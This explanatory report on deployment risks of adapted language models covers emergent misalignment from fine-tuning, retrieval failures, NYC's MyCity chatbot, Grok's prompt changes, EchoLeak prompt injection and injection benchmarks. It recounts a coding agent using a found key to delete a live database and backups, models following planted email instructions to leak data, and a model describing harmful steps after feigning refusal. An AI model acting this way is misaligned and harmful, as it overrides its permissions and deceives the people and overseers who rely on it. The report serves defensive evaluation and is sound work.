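A model with weakened refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful. For comparison with their insecure-code model, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another model to comply with harmful requests. It complied but did not show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code model typically still refused explicit harmful requests, yet volunteered harmful views and advice in reply to innocent questions. It could therefore do well on the insurer's list of 330 harmful requests.

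One of Nature's referees thought the finding unsurprising because earlier research had found a single direction inside language models that controls refusals. The referee reasoned that narrow training could therefore remove refusals everywhere. The researchers reply in the article's *Peer Review File* that refusals protect against malicious users, whereas their model misbehaved even without a malicious user. The comparison between the two models supports their reply.

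The difference also affects how often harm could occur. The insurer's handlers send 100,000 requests each year, and weakened refusals matter only for the five that are harmful. A model that gives a malicious answer to one ordinary request in a thousand would do so 100 times a year.

### A bad character inside the model

The leading explanation is that the training strengthens an internal representation of a bad character. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, where Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these down into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They selected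 the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested them by "steering" the model:

h′ = h + αd

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, d for the direction that represents the feature, and α for the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misconduct of the fine-tuned versions. Several other influential features related to sarcasm, including deliberately bad advice.

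Fine-tuning on insecure code could change a model's behaviour outside that task because the model learns in pre-training to imitate many characters, some of them villains. Fine-tuning may strengthen a feature that represents a villain, since this makes insecure code more likely and so reduces the training error. The same feature also influences answers about money and marriage, so those would change too.

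Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

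Steering experiments show that such features can cause misconduct, but they do not explain why training strengthens a general character when the model could have learned only to write bad code. The features also differ between datasets, so describing them as "a bad character" is a simplification.

### Corrective training and what it can hide

Wang and colleagues found the effect easy to reverse, at least by their measure. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%.

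Dubiński and colleagues followed insecure-code training with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code. The researchers used ordinary conversations, so the result does not show that OpenAI's correction with secure code would also leave misbehaviour that the standard questions miss.

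In the Nature article, too, a question's resemblance to the training data affected the model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences that a model had produced when instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The misconduct was strongest when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

Preventing the effect may be safer than correcting it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the effect often comes from training for too long. The researchers saved copies of open models during insecure-code training and tested each one. In five of seven affected runs, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, because the model they tracked was still improving at its task after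 the misconduct began to grow. Early stopping worked less well for training on reckless medical advice, where no copy met both conditions. Customers cannot get such copies of GPT-4o, but training it at 3% of the default learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Flawed medical, legal and financial advice

Few organisations would fine-tune an office assistant on insecure code, but they are more likely to include bad advice in the training data by accident. The insurer's 5,000 letters might include some from a year when handlers misread an exclusion and told policyholders that they had no claim. These letters would be polite and fluent, and a content filter would not flag them.

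To test data of this kind, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so skimming training data can miss the more harmful errors.

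The rates vary between models and fields. The *Peer Review File* lists results from a 2025 study by Chua, Betley and two colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same study for the effect of insecure code on Qwen3-32B.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |
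| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |

A buyer of Qwen3-32B who tried only the insecure-code experiment would have concluded that the model was immune.

### The share of bad examples

In the experiments above, all the training answers were bad. An insurer is more likely to have a few bad letters among many good ones. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of fixed size. For health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. For code, it took 75%. The toxic persona feature, however, became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model's answers to the test questions did not yet show any misconduct.

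Other mixing experiments also found low rates of misaligned answers to standard questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) is less helpful on this point. Its results show noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, but its conclusion warns of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%. The researchers also set GPT-4o to always give its most probable answer, which could miss misconduct that occurs in a minority of answers. Two of the three work for a company that supplies training data and so has an interest in buyers worrying about quality.

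Standard test questions probably lead evaluators to underestimate the danger of a small share of insecure code in the training data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix with 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Even with 5% insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers when prompted this way.

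Their experiment with recipes is closer to the insurer's case. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. If all the insurer's bad letters concern floods, the assistant might similarly give misaligned answers only when a user mentions water.

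### Models that resist

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over all the datasets. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

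| Model | Average change, all behaviours | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The fine-tuning affected the two newest models least, but only Qwen3.8 was almost unaffected. Its design may explain this, because the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. A different method might affect it more. Gemma 4 did well on average but became more deceptive. If it had deceived in 60% of the test cases before training, a change of 0.425 would bring that to 77%. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

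A model's size is not a reliable guide to whether fine-tuning will cause misconduct outside the task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, and the larger models more severely. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. None of these experiments includes a leading proprietary model from 2026.

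### Objections and replies

The 20% rate depends on the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 other questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. A Nature referee added that the rate was about 3% or less for the other models in the original version. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same 48 questions and that the effect also appeared in two large public benchmarks. They consider the exact rate less important than whether the effect exists, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. The rate still matters to a deployer, and 6% is a better estimate than 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate across a broad set of questions.

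The referee also doubted that anyone would train a commercial model on such data. The researchers mentioned sabotage and flawed examples written by another model as realistic ways this could happen, but conceded that the risk is low when an organisation selects its data carefully. OpenAI's experiments with human-written data support this. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real vulnerable code and on wrong answers to maths questions that people had posted. After they excluded incoherent versions of the model, misalignment stayed below 1%. Old letters by human handlers are therefore probably less risky than letters the insurer generates with another model to enlarge its dataset.

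Given these objections, a careful deployer is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment by accident. But the insurer may not know which of its letters are wrong, and a test takes only a day or two.

### Questions outside the trained task

After fine-tuning, the insurer should ask the assistant about matters that its letters do not cover, as well as testing its drafts and refusals. The questions could include a dispute with a colleague, a worry about money, a request for medical advice and an open question about what the assistant would do with more power. The insurer should also ask the same questions before fine-tuning, because the model may already give some unwanted answers.

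Asking many different questions matters more than repeating a few. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved at very different rates across 44 questions, most often on those about safety and harm. The insurer might ask each version 60 questions five times each, which gives 300 answers per version. If 1% of a version's answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, the 3/n rule gives about a 95% chance that at least one misaligned answer will appear among the 300. Reading the answers from both versions takes ten hours at a minute per answer.

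The questions should cover several kinds of misconduct. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight standard questions but had become more discriminatory. The insurer could add pairs of questions that differ only in a person's name or age, and questions with known answers to test whether the assistant misleads people. The insurer should also check the assistant's general ability, so that it does not mistake a confused answer for a malicious one.

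Some of the questions should look like the training data. The insurer can ask for advice on an unrelated problem in the form of a claims letter, or mention subjects from its letters, such as floods and storms. It should run the test with and without its usual system prompt, because an instruction to discuss only household claims may block the unrelated questions and hide a change in the weights that could still affect the letters.

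If the new version fails, the insurer should go back to the previous one, look for the letters that caused the failure and train again without them. Corrective training is quicker, but the insurer would then have to repeat the whole test, including the questions written as letters.

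## New York City's business chatbot and adaptation by prompts and documents

System prompts and retrieval don't change a model's weights, so they can't weaken its safety training as fine-tuning can. The assistant may still give bad answers. In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to tell business owners about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

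### Unlawful advice and inconsistent answers

The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot five months after its launch. The table gives examples from The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024. The answers on lockouts and rent came from a test by the housing director of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation.

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule |
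|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords can refuse tenants who use them | They can't, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| Tips | Employers can take workers' tips | They can't, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Lockouts | A landlord can lock out a tenant | Not after the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
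| Rent | The law sets no limits | Many apartments are rent-stabilised |

The Markup found similar errors in other languages. The five examples don't give an error rate, but they all concern basic rules that a business owner or landlord might well ask about.

The chatbot's answers also varied. It once told a reporter that landlords did have to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot answered correctly with probability p each time, the chance of ten wrong answers would be (1 − p)^10, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 26%. The chatbot was therefore probably right less than about a quarter of the time. A tester who asked only once could still have got the right answer and missed the problem.

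### The city's response

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot online. A spokesperson called it a pilot that had already given thousands of people accurate answers, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city also put a more prominent warning on the page, telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). A warning on a web page doesn't affect a model's answers unless someone also puts it in the model's input.

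At a council hearing in October 2024, an official from the city's technology office said that upgraded models had reduced errors. citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024) records that the official had no figures and couldn't describe the testing before launch.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the answers were still inconsistent. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they repeated the question, it answered in detail. It gave a useful answer about summer programmes for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

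The technology office replied that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. When calculated using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. People asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer, so the corrected range would mean roughly 80 to 170 questions a month without an accurate answer.

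The two sides also disagreed about how many users were dissatisfied. In July and August 2025, 70 people rated an answer and 50 of the ratings were negative, so the auditors reported a dissatisfaction rate of 71%. The office's figure of about 2.25% is close to 50 divided by all 2,200 questions, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage may be too high, because people who get a bad answer have more reason to rate it. The city could have settled the matter by grading a random sample of answers, as the loan agency did with its notes.

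Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that cutting it could save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its maintenance cost was unclear. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

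### How retrieval works

The city published little about the chatbot's design. At the council hearing, however, the official said that its business information came from a confined set of data, which suggests retrieval. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, describe the standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), with a short formula:

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

Here q is the user's question, D_k is the k most relevant passages, i is an instruction (for example, to answer only from those passages), and ⊕ joins these texts into one input. G is the language model and r is its response.

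Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. An and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs. When a question arrives, a search program called a retriever scores the passages and picks the best few (five in An and colleagues' experiments). Some retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Others convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's, so they can match "lock out" with "eviction". The software then assembles the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

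Retrieval can go wrong at several points. The store may not contain the right passage, perhaps because nobody added a new law. Even if it does, the retriever may pick other passages. For example, a landlord who asks about "Section 8" needs a page on discrimination by source of income, which a search for matching words could miss. Someone may also have planted hostile instructions in a passage.

The model can also misread a correct passage. An and colleagues gave eleven models 445 harmless questions, with passages that contained the right answer. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 77.8% correctly, and the worst, Gemma 7B, answered 42.5% correctly.

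Finally, the model may answer from what it learned in training. When An and colleagues supplied random passages instead, a model that followed its instructions to rely only on the documents should have got every question wrong. Phi-3 Medium still got 28.8% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%. The models probably used their training more often than this, because the figures count only correct answers. This could explain MyCity's answer about cash. If the search missed the 2020 law, the model may have given the rule that applies in much of the United States, that private businesses can refuse cash.

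Small failure rates at each step compound. Suppose the store contains the right passage for 95% of questions, the retriever finds it 90% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time. Only 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of the answers will be both correct and based on the documents. A buyer should record which passages the model received for each test question, because the remedy depends on which step failed. If a law is missing from the store, a document must be added, while a better model may help if the model received the right passage and still answered wrongly.

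Retrieval can nevertheless improve accuracy greatly. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open-weight models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered between 4% and 10% correctly without documents, and between 82% and 92% with the right passage. When the input mixed a little relevant evidence with distracting passages, they answered only 20% to 33% correctly. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the quality of the search.

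### Harmful answers from harmless documents

Giving a model documents to answer from can make it less safe. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and used an automatic filter, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers. With retrieval, eight of the models became markedly less safe, and Llama 3 8B's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The table separates the results by what the retriever found.

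| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were the most likely to lead to a harmful answer, but they were retrieved for only 5.3% of the questions. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's harmful answers followed safe documents. Gemma's low rate of harmful answers is misleading because the model also often refused harmless questions, wrongly replying that the passages did not contain the answer.

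An and colleagues read a sample of the harmful answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage on police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it had added information from its training, although it was instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well because summarising sources is unlike the tasks it covers, and that once a model starts to answer, it draws on anything it learned in training. They did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is a conjecture. A single passage changed some models' behaviour, and more passages generally made it worse.

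The newer study only partly supports this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the passages themselves, so they could separate the effect of a harmful answer in the documents from the effect of a related topic. All five models gave harmful answers most often when a passage contained the requested information. When the passages covered the same topic but lacked the answer, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or less often. Phi-4 did so slightly more often, and only Qwen 2.5 was clearly worse. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen 2.5 refused without documents. With related passages, it said they did not contain the information, then described the steps anyway.

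Random passages produced the safest behaviour, so a longer input alone doesn't explain the effect. An and colleagues' result for harmless documents therefore seems to depend on the model. But both studies find that a model's refusals without documents poorly predict its refusals with them. Neither includes a leading model from 2026, and the newer one tests models without the filters and safety instructions of a finished product. The insurer should repeat its 330 harmful requests with its document store connected.

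It should also check which answers count as harmful for its own purposes. An and colleagues' categories include the unauthorised practice of law, but they acknowledge that answering legal questions may be acceptable when the documents are statutes. A general list of harmful requests would probably not have exposed MyCity's main fault. A restaurant owner who asks whether she can refuse cash isn't making a harmful request, so the test has to be whether the answer is correct.

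### Grok's changed instructions

A system prompt can alter answers on every subject at once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

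xAI blamed another change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update to the surrounding code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back a set of discarded instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, they led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. They were active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

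xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model. This can explain a sudden change in behaviour, but the model's training still determined how it responded to the instructions, and Czopek thinks training probably played a part. xAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of the discarded instructions from that of the similar line it had added on purpose days before.

The New York Times obtained clearer evidence by testing Grok under successive prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the newspaper's questions had moved to the political right. The shift was strongest on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt had not overridden everything the model had learned.

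### Why a prompt is easier to reverse

A model's answer depends on the system prompt s, the user's question q and the weights θ. The probability of an answer y is

P(y | s, q; θ)

The software places the same instructions before every conversation, so a new line in them can affect the answer to every question as soon as it goes live. Developers also train their models to follow such instructions, which is why a few words can have a large effect.

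An organisation can reverse a prompt change by restoring the old text. The weights have not changed, so new conversations should return to the earlier behaviour. It can also delete one line and keep the rest. Undoing fine-tuning is harder, because restoring the old weights also discards everything useful the model learned from it, and removing a single fault means training again.

Restoring the prompt does not correct answers that people have already read. The insurer's handlers send about 400 requests per working day, so a faulty line left in the prompt for a day could affect about 400 drafts. Old answers can also return through retrieval. Willison quotes a later xAI statement that when users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt again.

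An organisation also has to know what the prompt contains. Grok's discarded instructions entered the prompt through other code, so an employee who checked only the intended prompt would have missed them. The insurer may write only part of its assistant's prompt, so it should ask for a log of the complete input the model receives.

### The price of a narrow prompt

A prompt that limits an assistant to a few subjects can reduce the number of wrong answers people receive. Suppose a city chatbot gets 1,000 questions and answers 100 of them wrongly. A narrower prompt makes it decline 300 questions, including 70 that it would have got wrong. It now gives 700 answers, 30 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 4%. But 230 people who would have received a correct answer now have to look elsewhere.

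New York seems to have made this kind of trade-off. After the 2024 reports, the city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. In 2025 the technology office reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes, including one about who the mayor was.

Instructions are also an unreliable way to make a model rely only on its documents. In An and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness rates were nearly the same whether the prompt told the model to use only the documents or also allowed it to use its own knowledge. Software outside the model can enforce a stricter limit, for example by withholding any answer that doesn't link to a retrieved passage. MyCity's page told users to check the links, but The Markup found that the chatbot often gave none. A link lets a business owner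 see the rule before acting on the answer, though it doesn't prove that the answer reflects the page correctly.

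## A Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw and the risk of access to company data

An assistant that searches a company's mail and files can expose much more confidential information than MyCity's chatbot, which drew on public web pages. In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have used the flaw to steal company data by sending an employee a single email.

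### What EchoLeak exposed

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If they later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot's search could retrieve it, and the model could then follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker. The attack got past several protections, including a filter for this kind of instruction.

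The data at risk potentially included everything Copilot could access for that employee, such as chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default settings had left most organisations exposed.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high (GCVE, 2025). Both ratings describe an easy network attack that needs no account and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data. Neither rating takes into account which data a particular company lets Copilot reach, so an insurer with medical reports in its shared folders had more to lose than the scores suggest.

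Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the patch that month, according to Goldman and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft installed the patch on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything.

Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Customers could hardly have confirmed this, because the attack also made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. Microsoft, which runs the service, was much better placed to look for signs of an attack.

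### Why a model follows instructions in an email

EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. The model receives the system prompt, retrieved documents and the user's question as one text, and it cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Developers can train it to give the system prompt more weight, which makes it less likely to follow planted instructions, but it may still do so.

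Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model takes in both as text.

Prompt injection differs from the misuse that a harmfulness rate measures. The insurer's handler might ask a harmless question while a plumber's report contains the attacker's instruction. The instruction may look harmless too, because forwarding a file is ordinary office work. A model that refuses all 330 harmful test requests could therefore still send a policyholder's file to a stranger.

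### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger comes from combining three things in one system: private data, text an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. The insurer's assistant would have all three if it could open claims files, read incoming email and send replies. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, but also makes the assistant less useful to the handlers.

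| What the insurer removes | Effect on an attacker | What handlers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access to claims files | There is little to steal | The assistant can't use the details of a claim |
| Incoming emails and outside documents | The attacker can't plant instructions there | Handlers must read and summarise reports themselves |
| Every way to send data out | Stolen data stays inside the company | Handlers must send letters themselves |

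The third option often adds the least work, since a handler who already checks each draft can also press "send". Willison lists more than a dozen similar flaws and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them by blocking the route through which data could leave. But blocking every route is hard, because even a link in an answer can carry data to an outside server when someone clicks it.

Other kinds of harm also remain possible once the route for sending data out of the company is closed. A planted instruction could make the assistant describe an excluded claim as covered, and the handler might then approve it. The insurer would lose money even though no data had left the company.

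### When the assistant can also act

An agent with permission to change records can do damage even without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. According to Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent found an access key in the company's code, used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the database and the backups. The agent apologized afterwards, according to the title of Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026).

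Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so only limits set in advance would have helped. The key mattered more than the task because it gave the agent powers the task did not need. An organisation that reviews an agent's official permissions but leaves passwords in files the agent can read has checked only part of the agent's access. The agent could also reach the backups, so they were useless against this failure.

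A Swedish television production apparently suffered a similar loss in October 2026. An AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted a season's finished edit weeks before release, erasing months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, and the count can't give a failure rate without the number of agents in use, but it does show that PocketOS was not an isolated case.

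Prompt injection makes such permissions more dangerous, because an outsider may be able to influence how the agent uses them. If the insurer's assistant can pay claims, a planted instruction could redirect a payment.

### How often models resist injected instructions

In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes, or about 3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attackers could see the full conversation, which a real outsider usually can't.

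Even the lowest rate gives limited comfort, because an attacker can try again. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate of at least one success was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, so the model apparently withstood repeated attempts in some situations. Extra safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

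In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single resistance rate can't apply to every product built on it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed against direct attacks in chat but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

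*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found higher average attack success rates than the competition, although the two measured success differently. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model and 15.4% according to a fixed set of checks. By the language model's judgement, GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to do best at 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to be compromised, so buyers should check how much of the work it completed before they credit it with good security.

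Newer models don't always resist prompt injection better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking such attacks, according to an analysis by CAISS researchers, summarised by the Norwegian research institute Simula. The researchers complain that Anthropic reported this decline without drawing attention to it, under a reassuring headline.

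The insurer can safely test the assistant by placing harmless instructions in test emails, such as a request to include a particular word in the reply, and counting how often the assistant follows them. If it ignores all of 300 independent attempts, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of attacks of that kind. A skilled attacker would look for a different kind, so a good result would not justify giving the assistant more access.

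### Limiting access and what it costs

The insurer has more control over what the assistant can reach than over whether it follows a planted instruction. It can start by giving the assistant only the access each task needs. When a handler opens a claim, the assistant might see that claim and the relevant policy but no other customer's file. A successful injection would then expose one policyholder's data instead of thousands. But the assistant couldn't notice that three claims from different customers include the same photograph of a flooded kitchen, a possible sign of fraud.

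Software should enforce the limit, because a system prompt that forbids deletion only makes it less likely. An account without permission to delete cannot be used to delete anything.

The assistant should also have its own account. If it works through a handler's account, it can reach everything the handler can, and the records may not show which of them changed a file. With a separate account, the insurer can see what the assistant did and shut it off without locking out the handler, but someone has to maintain these accounts. A single account with broad access, shared by all handlers, would be worse than no separate account, because a junior handler could use the assistant to read files that the company's permissions would otherwise hide.

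The insurer can require a person to approve payments and other consequential actions. If the assistant proposes 60 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checks take two hours. Requiring approval only for the ten payments above €1,000 would cut this to 20 minutes, but an attacker could then aim for many small payments. A daily limit on the total would cap that loss.

Approval works only if the approver sees the real recipient and amount, taken from the payments system and not from the assistant's summary, which the planted instruction may also have shaped. People who approve dozens of correct requests a day may also stop reading them. Developers are moving towards fewer interruptions. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode", which lets an agent take many steps without asking the user each time, the default on several plans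 for its coding agent, Claude Code. That may be reasonable for code in an isolated test environment, where mistakes are easy to undo, but bank transfers are hard to undo.

Logs of the assistant's inputs and actions help the insurer find out which files an attacker saw and which records to restore, though they don't prevent damage. They also create a privacy risk, since a full log contains the same medical and financial details as the claims. The insurer should keep the log, like its backups, where the assistant can't change it.

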